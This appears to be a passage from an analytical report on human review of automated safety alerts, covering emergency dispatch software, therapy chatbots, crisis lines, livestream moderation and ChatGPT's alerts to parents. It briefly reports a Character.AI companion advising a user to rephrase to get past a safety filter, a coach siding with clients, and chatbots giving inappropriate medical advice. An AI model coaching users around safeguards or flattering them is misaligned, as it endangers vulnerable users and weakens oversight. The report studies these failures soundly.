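Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no other randomized trial on recognising cardiac arrest. A Swedish trial has since tested software advice on a different decision at dispatch centres, and staff mostly followed the advice.

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations in which one ambulance became available while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The ambulance dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. The screen then randomly either marked the patient with the highest risk score or marked no one. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had assessed the patients and chose who would get the ambulance.

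The ambulance went to the patient the software ranked highest in 80.9% of the 660 situations with the marking and 54.0% of the 585 without it. The choices also got somewhat better. The first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst in 68.3% of cases with the marking and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have picked that patient in 55.7% of cases.

The evidence for improved accuracy is weak. The odds ratio is 1.28, with a confidence interval that starts at 1.00, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that using a different random seed to fill in missing data can make the result non-significant. They also stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases so that the results could go into a doctoral thesis. The shift in behaviour, from 54.0% to 80.9%, is far too large for these problems to cast doubt on it.

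The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because no ambulance left before the next comparison. Of these, 200 had started without a marking, which suggests that some dispatchers pressed the button again in the hope of getting one.

They followed this software, while Copenhagen's dispatchers seem to have ignored theirs. In this trial, they had asked for the advice, the calls were over, and nobody had yet committed to an answer. Agreeing with the software also required no extra ambulance, because one would leave either way. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, but the two trials differ in too many ways to tell which one does.

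Dispatchers' overrides made their choices worse on balance, since 72.2% would have been right if they had always sent the ambulance to the patient the software marked. The software also colour-coded its confidence, but dispatchers followed high-confidence markings about as often as low-confidence ones (81.7% and 80.3%), even though the high-confidence markings were right more often (78.5% and 67.4%).

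Stroke would be a better test of live alerts than cardiac arrest, because dispatchers miss strokes more often. According to *LiVE-STROKE*, Copenhagen's dispatchers recognise 64% of strokes on the emergency line and only 25% on the out-of-hours helpline. So far, researchers have tested stroke recognition models only on recorded calls. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) tested a Copenhagen model in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, and Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested one in Norway in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*.

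The Norwegian model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, and it detected nine of 14 strokes that operators had missed. Strokes made up almost a quarter of its test calls, but they account for roughly one in a hundred real calls in Bergen. At that rate, only about 4% of the model's alerts would be genuine. Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the alert threshold, and a stricter one would raise that percentage but miss more strokes. Currently, the model would give dispatchers more reason for distrust than the Copenhagen model did.

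### Seattle's prompts

Corti's software is already prompting dispatchers on live calls in Seattle, for nearly the opposite purpose. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the software has processed all of the fire department's 911 medical calls since December 2023. When a call seems minor enough, the software displays a message suggesting that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away.

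Unlike a false alert in Copenhagen, which sent help to somebody who didn't need it, a false prompt in Seattle can delay help for somebody who does. American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line, and the usual time standards do not apply to ambulances that its nurses order. In 2022, before the prompts began, a retired woman, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours for one of these ambulances and died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate that the contractor has settled. The city does not track these waits, so it would have trouble noticing if the prompts led to more of them.

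Seattle's dispatchers do seem to respond to the prompts. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, according to the fire department, which corrected the 50% figure in a Corti press release. The 32% is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group, and the department could not give Beekman any measures of whether callers fared better or worse. The rise could reflect good prompts that dispatchers were right to accept, automation bias, or some other change at the same time.

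The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he told a symposium in 2025 that they had not. One possible reason is that the dispatchers who already transferred many callers were also the most willing to accept a prompt. Sayre nevertheless considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

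Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, which protects their authority to disagree. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that fire chief Harold Scoggins stressed at a council hearing in September 2026 that the decision still rests with dispatchers. Copenhagen's dispatchers had the same freedom, but that does not show how well they used it. Officials told the hearing that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme but gave no details. Sayre holds a post at the university, so it matters who carries out the evaluation.

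A 2019 warning to the department became public in November 2026. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a city technology officer told the department that using AI on medical calls carried equity risks, and recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. The advice apparently had little effect. In the memo, the officer named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts have called on the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

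The concern about accents has some support from Copenhagen, where language barriers were present in 23% of the cardiac arrests that the software missed. Seattle's software is designed to detect something else, so its error rates may differ. Dispatchers also do worse when there is a language barrier, so it matters whether the prompts widen or narrow that gap, but nobody has published an answer.

The city has examined a different Corti product more closely. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot in which an app transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. Crews must tell patients about the app beforehand and leave it off if a patient objects. Callers to 911 got no such notice about the prompts, and it would be hard to offer them a choice during an emergency.

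### Suggesting words instead of raising an alert

In at least one randomized trial, live advice changed what people said. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested software that advised tutors while they taught school pupils by text chat. The software offered several teaching strategies with draft replies, and the tutor could pick one, edit it or write something else. Tutors with the software taught better and more often used strategies that promote deeper learning, and less experienced tutors gained the most.

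An alert is a claim about the situation, such as "this patient may be in cardiac arrest". The dispatcher has to decide whether to believe it, often against their own impression, and then work out what to say next. A suggestion gives a tutor the next thing to say. The tutor does not have to admit being wrong, can use only part of the suggestion, and loses little if it is poor.

Several other differences favoured the tutors. They worked in text, which gave them time to read, and could use help at almost any point in a lesson, while cardiac arrests occur in fewer than one emergency call in a hundred. The tutoring software's developers expect it to help experienced teachers less, and Copenhagen's dispatchers were medical professionals. Suggestions can also lead to automation bias, because sending a mediocre draft is easier than writing a good reply.

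In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, a program called CORA shows 911 dispatchers which details they have collected from a caller, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. The county's director compares it to an assistant with a checklist.

A cardiac arrest alert could take the same form. The screen might read "Ask the caller to put a hand on the patient's belly and tell you each time it rises" instead of showing a warning. Dispatchers in France and Singapore already use this check, and recognised between 61% and 93% of arrests in the studies that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues reviewed. The check is useful whether or not the software is right, so a dispatcher could follow the suggestion without trusting the software.

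No trial has compared the two kinds of message on emergency calls. The closest evidence is a Danish study in the same review, in which dispatchers were trained to use their existing list of questions strictly on every call. Recognition rose from 82% to 93%, and pop-up reminders were among the things that helped. The study had no randomized control group, but the 11-point rise is larger than the trial could have achieved even if dispatchers had followed every alert.

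## What staffed services report: therapy apps, crisis lines, schools and livestreams

The Copenhagen trial could measure what its alerts changed because the software hid half of them at random. Companies and charities that already pay people to respond to alerts rarely hide any for comparison. They publish counts of conversations and interventions, and sometimes an account of what went wrong and how they fixed it. These reports can show that an arrangement is workable and roughly how much staff time it takes, but not that the reviewers made anyone safer, because there is no comparison group of similar users without reviewers.

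Low intervention counts are especially hard to interpret. If a service's staff stepped in three times in a year, few of its users may have been in danger, or its software may have missed most of those who were.

### Grow Therapy's pauses

Grow Therapy, a US company with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians in its network, offers clients an AI coach to use between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* how the company supervised 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

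Every message from a client goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply. The other checks for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence by a partner, using context instead of matching keywords. If the concern is mild, the coach asks a follow-up question, such as whether a client who describes fights at home feels safe there. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows the 988 Lifeline and sends an alert to the therapist's online portal. The chat stays closed until the therapist reopens it.

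The client gets the helpline number without waiting for anyone, but can't use the coach again until the therapist reopens it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the therapist is on the loop for the pause and in the loop for the reopening. If the therapist doesn't open the portal until Monday, the client is locked out of the coach all weekend.

Unlike most reviewers, the therapist knows the client and can tell whether a gloomy message is out of character. ChatGPT's alerts to families also reach people who know the user, though few of them have clinical training. The software responds quickly, but therapists may be with other clients or asleep when an alert arrives. Scult and colleagues don't report how long therapists take to respond, how many conversations the software paused, or how often therapists reopened them.

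Alert fatigue is unlikely to be the problem for these therapists. More than half of them have at least one client who uses the coach. If the software paused one conversation in a hundred (an invented figure), the 12,500 therapists would each get an average of about one alert every three years. At that rate, many therapists would be dealing with their first alert.

Clinicians who read conversations afterwards noticed that Grow Therapy's software was interrupting clients with panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis resources unnecessarily. A panic attack usually peaks within minutes, so a client could lose access to the coach during the attack and regain it long after the attack was over. Grow Therapy had tested for false alarms with simulated conversations before release, but the tests evidently missed this problem.

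The company then adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say that this reduced needless interruptions without weakening the detection of real danger, but they give no figures for either. The second claim is much harder to establish, because reviewers see needless pauses whenever they look at paused chats, but to find dangers the software missed, they have to read chats it didn't pause. If one in a thousand of those chats contained a missed emergency, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 1,000 included none.

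Clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, as well as safety events, unusually long conversations and those that another model scored as poor. They judged a conversation poor about four times as often when the model had flagged it as when it had not. The scores are therefore useful for deciding what to read, though the fourfold ratio could come from rates of 80% and 20% or of 4% and 1%.

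Clinicians were less likely to see a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the safety software had intervened. Scult and colleagues infer that the intervention had already resolved the problem. That may be true, but clinicians who knew about the intervention may also have judged more leniently, or the scoring model may have given lower scores to conversations that ended abruptly.

Reviewers who read conversations afterwards can find faults that a live reviewer would probably miss. Grow Therapy's clinicians noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side against other people, partly because it remembered so much of what the client had already said about them, so the company shortened the coach's memory. Such a conversation may contain no single alarming message, which would leave an alert system with little to flag.

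Reviewing can also be dull. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's chats for three months. The tutors disliked the repetition and were never sure that their comments mattered, with some reason, since their feedback went into the assistant only once. A filter that let them choose which chats to read made the task more interesting, but no change to the interface removed their uncertainty. Grow Therapy's clinicians, by contrast, can see when their findings change a threshold.

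Scult and colleagues argue against having clinicians review every output, because it isn't feasible at scale and because people who watch for rare errors soon stop noticing them. Feasibility depends on the kind of review. The coach had about 1,160 conversations a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 97 hours a day, or twelve eight-hour shifts, which is expensive but doesn't sound impossible for a company with 25,000 clinicians. Approving each reply before the client sees it would be far harder, since someone would have to follow every chat live. The argument about attention relies on the kind of vigilance research that Mackworth began, and the paper has no data on whether Grow Therapy's own reviewers miss more as a shift goes on.

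Three of the five authors work for the company, one advises it and one is collaborating with it on research. These ties hardly weaken the panic finding, since companies have little reason to invent their own mistakes. They matter more for favourable figures, such as the 61.9% of conversations in which the client's language became more hopeful by the end. A language model classified the conversations, and there was no comparison group, such as clients who wrote in a diary instead.

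### Therabot's night shift

Researchers at Dartmouth College did have people read everything, on a much smaller scale. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial in which 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had access to a therapy chatbot called Therabot, while 104 others did not. After eight weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users diagnosed with depression.

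Accounts differ on when staff reviewed Therabot's messages. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed all of them before users saw them. That is almost certainly wrong, because staff contacted participants to correct replies they had already received. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes staff checking messages after Therabot had sent them. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, gives a similar account in Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025). He says the team monitored every message in "near real-time", and that he read nearly all of them himself during the first half of the trial and lost a good deal of sleep doing so.

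Jacobson doesn't specify how long "near real-time" is, so it could mean two minutes or an hour. The difference matters most at night, and Dartmouth reports that Therabot use rose at times such as the middle of the night.

In the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from the chatbot, Therabot, such as medical advice. Participants used Therabot for about six hours each, so there was roughly one safety intervention for every 42 hours of conversation and one correction for every 49. Staff monitored the conversations for eight weeks and made about two safety interventions a week.

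Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when Therabot's crisis detector finds high-risk language, a button flashes on the screen, offering to connect the user to 911, 988 or a crisis text service. At the same time, a staff member calls or texts the user to assess the danger. Therabot keeps talking throughout, even if the user ignores the button and won't answer the phone. Jacobson's reason is that people should be able to keep using something they are already willing to engage with, and that shutting down the conversation could do serious harm.

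The detector sometimes flags people who talk about death but don't intend to act on it. With Therabot, they get an unwanted phone call but can continue the conversation. On Grow Therapy's system, a similar false alarm could close the chat.

The randomized trial compared Therabot and the people monitoring it with a waiting list, so it can't show how much the monitoring contributed or whether the chatbot would be safe without it. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that a study team has to be ready to intervene, "possibly right away", when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or the software responds badly.

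In later versions, Jacobson wants people to read only what the software flags. The trial was a good chance to find out what that would miss, because staff read everything and could count how many of the 15 safety cases the detector had caught by itself. The 13 corrections are more worrying, because a detector that looks for users in crisis isn't designed to flag medical advice the chatbot gives to a calm user. Staff would see those errors only if a separate detector flagged them.

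### When reviewers have nothing to stop

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched all 100 conversations between clinic patients and a chatbot called AMIE, and never had to stop one for safety. With a sample that small, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. The patients knew they were being watched, which may have made them less likely to challenge the chatbot with things they had read online.

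*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call. The developers had deliberately made the detector very sensitive and had excluded people at higher risk. The pilot shows that a clinician can keep up with false alarms from people who are mostly well. No real emergency occurred, so the pilot couldn't test whether the clinician would have acted in time.

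Much slower review can be enough when the chatbot has a narrower job. The staff in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* read conversations two or three times a week, looking for harmful suggestions from the chatbot. That should catch bad advice about nicotine patches before many people receive it, but it would be too slow to help a user who said they meant to die that night.

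*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of the research, found only a few chatbots with people overseeing them during use. Moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content for Clare and Emohaa, and trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring. The review ranks Therabot's human-in-the-loop oversight as the most rigorous, although in Baum and Laux's sense its staff were on the loop rather than in it.

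### Crisis lines and schools

People who text a crisis line have already asked for a human being, so software only has to set the order in which their messages are read. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, ranks waiting texters by the risk it detects in their first messages. Its supervisors also watch volunteers' conversations live, and if they spot a problem they can advise the volunteer during the conversation.

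Moving someone up a queue is one of the mildest interim automatic actions. The person never notices, and the counsellor can correct a wrong score by talking to them. The people who move down wait longer, mainly during a burst, when the queue is long.

Crisis lines can also check their software more easily than most services, because counsellors eventually talk to nearly everyone and can find out how many people with low scores were in serious danger. The exceptions are people who give up before anyone answers. People with low scores wait longest and are probably the most likely to leave, so the data can miss some of the ranking's worst mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is.

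Pupils using school accounts haven't asked for help, and many may not expect a stranger to read what they write. Companies such as Gaggle scan pupils' writing for signs of danger, and their reviewers screen the alerts before anyone contacts the school. This screening makes false-alarm rates hard to compare, because a company may count alerts its reviewers dismissed, while a head teacher will count phone calls about writing that turned out to be homework.

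Even when a reviewer calls the school quickly, how soon someone reaches the pupil depends on the time of day. During lessons, staff can find the pupil within minutes. At eleven at night the building is empty, and a reviewer who can't reach a parent or a member of staff may have only the police left to call. This could lead to a police visit that a later apology can't undo, even if the alarming line came from a short story.

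### Moderators for livestreams

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, proposed in June 2025 that platforms with livestreaming should have human moderators available at all times. Platforms would need to give users a clear way to report a stream that showed a risk of imminent physical harm, and moderators would have to review it and act in real time. One of Ofcom's reasons was that illegal material spreads quickly during a crisis, such as a livestreamed terrorist attack. The law firm Wiggin noted that the rule would have applied to every service that offers livestreaming.

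On a livestream, the alert comes from a viewer, so response time includes how long the viewer takes to decide that the danger is real and report it. The moderator then joins partway through, as a reviewer of a flagged chat does, but can't skim ahead to see what happens next.

For a small service, the main cost would be keeping someone on duty. A week has 168 hours, so having one moderator always available takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Those employees might wait a month for a report. Large platforms would have enough reports to keep moderators busy, but some reports would have to wait in a queue.

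Open Rights Group's *The Online Safety Act is Coming for Livestreaming* called the wider package, which also covered recommendations, a new wave of censorship for video platforms. The BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral* reported that other groups thought the proposals exposed deeper problems with the Online Safety Act.

Ofcom has since dropped its proposal to require human moderators for livestreams. Its *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, announces its decisions on the remaining proposals. LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams* reports that the regulator was "uncertain" whether the rule would be effective. Ofcom is keeping the requirement for a way to report imminent physical harm.

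Ofcom also dropped separate restrictions on children's livestreams. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* attributes that decision to the government's plan to ban under-16s from some social media. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called Ofcom's decision astonishing and said it left 16- and 17-year-olds with weaker protection. The government has said platforms will have to restrict livestreaming by default for that age group.

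Ofcom's doubt about moderators is reasonable, because the staffed services described here have measured so little. But the reporting rule Ofcom kept depends heavily on the moderator rule, which it dropped. A report of imminent harm is useful only if somebody reads it while the harm is still imminent, and providing a reporting button doesn't ensure that anyone is on duty to read it. LBC quotes Ofcom as calling the button "a step in the right direction" and acknowledging that more would be needed.

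Ofcom also proposed in 2025 that platforms should stop recommending material that shows signs of being illegal until somebody has reviewed it. This temporary step is automatic, so it doesn't depend on a moderator being quick. It does fairly little harm to a harmless stream, which stays online but attracts fewer new viewers for a while. It limits the spread of a livestreamed attack but does nothing for a streamer who is about to hurt themselves. The November package includes a measure to keep illegal content out of children's recommendations.

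Platforms can also decide in advance who may go live. TikTok raised its minimum age for livestreaming from 16 to 18 in 2022, and YouTube announced a minimum of 16 from July 2025, according to the BBC.

### Pausing or carrying on

| Service | First step after an alert | Who takes it | How soon a person looks | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow Therapy's coach | Pause the chat, show 988, notify the therapist | Software | Unknown | The therapist can reopen the chat, but not restore the lost time |
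| Therabot trial | Flash a crisis button while staff call or text | Software and staff | "Near real-time" | The user can ignore the button, but staff can't take back a call |
| Crisis text line | Move the person up the queue | Software | When a counsellor is free | Yes, while the person is waiting |
| School monitoring | Screen the alert, then contact the school | Company reviewer | Varies | No, once the school has acted on it |
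| Ofcom's dropped livestream rule | Review the reported stream | Moderator | In real time, if the rule worked | The platform could restore a stream, but viewers would have missed part of it |

When a user seems to be in danger, Grow Therapy closes the chatbot conversation, while Therabot keeps it open. Each choice makes sense for its own service. Grow Therapy instructs its chatbot coach not to handle crises, so an open chat would leave the client talking to software that isn't allowed to help. Therabot tries to help, and during the trial its staff phoned the user at the same time. A company that kept the chat open without those staff would be taking a much bigger risk.

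A pause also protects the client only from that chatbot, and someone locked out can open a general-purpose one in seconds. Scult and colleagues say that in their experience clients generally see the advantage of a supervised coach, but they give no figures on what people do after a pause.

Users may also learn how to avoid being interrupted. When Hepburn tried Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, in June 2025, certain words appeared to stop the conversation, and a companion on the site advised rephrasing to avoid them. The sentence that set off Therabot's emergency button, about feeling overwhelmed and having thoughts of not wanting to be here, got past Character.AI's filter. Grow Therapy's model analyzes meaning, so it should be harder to get around by changing a word. But a client whose coach was paused after they mentioned suicide might not mention it next time, which would make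 the next emergency harder to detect.

Grow Therapy could test whether this happens. It already tests new versions of the coach against the current one in live use. For borderline alerts, the software could randomly either pause the chat or leave it open with the helpline on the screen, and send the therapist the same notice either way. The therapists could then record how clients in each group fared, including whether they came back to the coach and what they were still willing to tell it. The panic cases would have been a good first test, since the reviewers already thought those pauses were doing more harm than good.

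## ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts: stated procedure and outside tests

ChatGPT keeps talking to users who mention suicide or self-harm, as Therabot did. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to alert someone other than the user, and the procedure has no step in which staff phone the user. The alert goes to a parent with a linked account if the user is a teenager, or to a friend or relative the user chose in advance if the user is an adult, as with the sister in the first section's example.

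### The stated procedure

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps for adults:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If the software finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
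4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
5. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief email, text or in-app message. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no chat details or transcript.

The monitoring and the notice to the user happen during the chat, when ChatGPT may also show a helpline number without waiting for a reviewer. The human review and the message to the parent or trusted contact usually come after the chat has ended.

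ChatGPT notifies the user automatically before the review ends, which can help even if the reviewer is slow, because the user may call the contact first. But users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who doesn't want that person to know could try to prevent the alert by removing them before the review ends.

The procedure for teenagers is similar. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before a parent is alerted, and the parent does not receive a transcript. The page does not mention notifying the teenager at that point. OpenAI warns parents that the alerts are "not real-time monitoring". It handles threats of violence differently, and ChatGPT may end those conversations or suspend the account.

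### From hours to under one hour

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the alerts to parents in September 2025 but did not say how quickly they would arrive. Hembree reported in *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* that parents could expect them hours after the software flagged a conversation. When OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026, it said it strives to review that feature's notifications in under one hour.

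The hour covers only the review, not detection or the time the contact takes to notice the message. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the hour applies to the average alert or to nearly every alert. If review times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes, about one alert in 20 would still take more than an hour.

In the first section's example, a reviewer who took the full hour would have finished at 22:54, long after the woman had left the chat. By the earlier estimate, a one-hour response is in time for about 2% of chats. If the sister's delay had stayed the same, the flatmate would have knocked at 23:16, 14 minutes before the deadline.

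Many crises last longer than that one. A 2025 news article, *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*, quotes a letter from experts who say the most acute suicidal crises typically resolve within 24 to 48 hours. An alert that arrives an hour after the chat could still help many people.

OpenAI has not published how long its reviews actually take. The only measured times come from outside testers, who received four alerts.

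### Testing the alerts

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test AI products that children use (Common Sense Media, 2026). In October, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before and half after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. The product is a set of safeguards and study features for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

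Many of those prompts were about homework or friendship. To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. They posed as four invented teenagers: one planning suicide, one who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and two with eating disorders. The chats lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all were explicit from the first few exchanges. No alert arrived within an hour or later.

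The four alerts came from the institute's wider tests of how ChatGPT responds to mental health problems.

| Test | Account | Prompts that warranted a crisis referral | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated test | More than a dozen new free accounts | Explicit disclosures in every chat | 0 | – |
| Wider test, July–August | One 13-year-old's | 541 of 990 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
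| Wider test, August–September | Another 13-year-old's | 251 of 450 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Press accounts differ on the number of alerts. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* described "only a handful of alerts" after the long chats on new accounts. The institute's full assessment lists none for those accounts and four elsewhere, and Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) gives the same count. Three of the four alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, and one an eating disorder.

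Two alerts from 541 prompts don't give a miss rate, because psychiatrists had marked prompts that deserved a crisis referral, which is a lower bar than telling a parent, and one alert could reasonably cover a whole afternoon of messages. The delays are also ambiguous. The alerts don't include the time of the conversation, so a later message may have triggered the alert that came after three days. Even so, a parent would have learned nothing during those three days, which is longer than the experts say an acute crisis typically lasts.

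Until an alert arrives, the teenager has only the chatbot's response. On suicide and self-harm prompts that warranted a referral, ChatGPT named a hotline in 88% of responses before the August launch and 77% after it. Before the launch, nearly all its responses to prompts that warranted a referral included a question, often a check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, 13% did. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. Fewer questions probably also make a reviewer's job harder, because the transcript contains fewer answers about whether the danger is immediate.

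### The dispute over activation

OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have begun and ended before parental controls had finished activating. It had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its findings. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that alerts also failed well after three hours.

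The institute did not publish how many accounts were in each group. If all 13 accounts were working and none produced an alert, the true chance of an alert could still be as high as 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If only six of the 13 had been linked for long enough, it could be as high as 39%. Either rate would be poor for such explicit conversations, but the higher one would make it much more plausible that OpenAI is partly right.

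According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched. This doesn't answer the objection, because a fully launched feature can still be inactive on an account linked an hour ago. Alerts about eating disorders went live only on 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, and the institute doesn't date their chats. One of its screenshots, taken on a linked 16-year-old's free account, is from 17 September, so at least some of this testing probably came after the alerts went live.

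OpenAI's objection is weak against the wider tests, which ran for weeks. The delay after linking accounts was also a problem for families, since OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, didn't mention it at the start of August 2026. A parent who linked accounts because they were worried about their child that evening would have had no reason to suspect that the alerts weren't working yet. OpenAI has since added that the delay may last up to a few hours.

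Both sides have interests in the outcome. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute receives funding from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and the Los Angeles Times names the OpenAI Foundation among the funders. This funding is unlikely to explain such a harsh rating. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media sponsored California's new law on chatbots and children, so it has a reason to show that companies' own safeguards fall short, although OpenAI endorsed the law too.

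### Why a missing alert is hard to interpret

The testers could see only whether an alert arrived, the last step of the procedure. A missing alert could have several causes, and each would need a different fix.

| Possible reason | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Alerts were not yet active on the account | Times of linking and activation |
| The detector missed the danger | Whether the software flagged the chat, and at which message |
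| A reviewer decided against an alert | The reviewer's decision and reason |
| The review was slow | Times at which the alert joined the queue and a reviewer opened and closed it |
| The message went astray | Delivery records for the email, text or app notification |

A reviewer may also have been right not to send an alert. The 14-year-old in the tests lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. A careful reviewer might well withhold an alert to him, but in the institute's count that would look the same as a failure to detect anything.

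The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history instead of the severity of what a teenager writes. Its results also fit a simpler explanation, that accounts with hundreds of crisis messages had more chances to set off an alert. In the wider tests, four alerts followed 792 prompts that warranted a referral, or about one per 200. If every such message had that chance, whatever the account's history, and 13 new accounts sent 20 each, the chance of seeing no alerts would be 27%. With only six active accounts, it would be over half. The new accounts' messages were unusually explicit, which makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

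The new accounts were also free, while those that produced alerts were on a paid plan. The first alert of the second round is dated 28 August, three days after that round began, so the account that triggered it had weeks of history only if testers had used it before the round. The evidence better supports the institute's narrower conclusion that parents can't count on an alert the first time a teenager discloses a crisis.

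OpenAI presumably holds most of the data in the table, so it could settle the argument over these accounts by publishing what happened to each one. For real users, it could publish how many chats the software flags, how many of those lead to an alert, and what share of reviews take longer than an hour, with nights counted separately. Estimating how many chats the detector misses would also require a sample of unflagged chats, like Grow Therapy's.

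Outside testers could learn more from the adult version of the alerts. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, users are always notified when a conversation goes to human review. If a tester with a trusted contact saw no notice, the detector must not have flagged the chat. If the notice appeared but the contact heard nothing, any fault came after detection. Such tests would take reviewers' time away from real cases, so they should be few and OpenAI should know when they are happening.

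### What Adam's Law requires

California's Adam's Law (SB 1119), which deals with alerts to parents, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The bill became Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026 on 10 September (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). Its rules on crisis response take effect on 1 July 2027.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to take at least one of two actions once it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The company can notify a linked parent "as soon as practicable", if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to the 988 Lifeline or an equivalent service.

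A company can therefore comply without alerting any parent, as long as it provides the helpline connection. The California State Senate's press release on the bill's passage, *A Victory for Children*, describes the law as requiring notice to a parent and doesn't mention the helpline alternative. The institute reports that ChatGPT failed tests tied to the law's provision on parental alerts, but failing to alert parents would not by itself put OpenAI in breach, even after July 2027.

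The law also sets no time limit in hours. According to a committee analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required notice within 12 hours of a linked account showing a substantial risk of harm. That would be far too slow for the woman in the first section's example, who had 98 minutes. But the draft counted time from when the risk appeared, while the enacted law counts it from when the company determines that the threat is credible and imminent. If an alert waits three days for a reviewer, the company may not have determined anything yet, so the law places no clear limit on how long an alert can wait for review.

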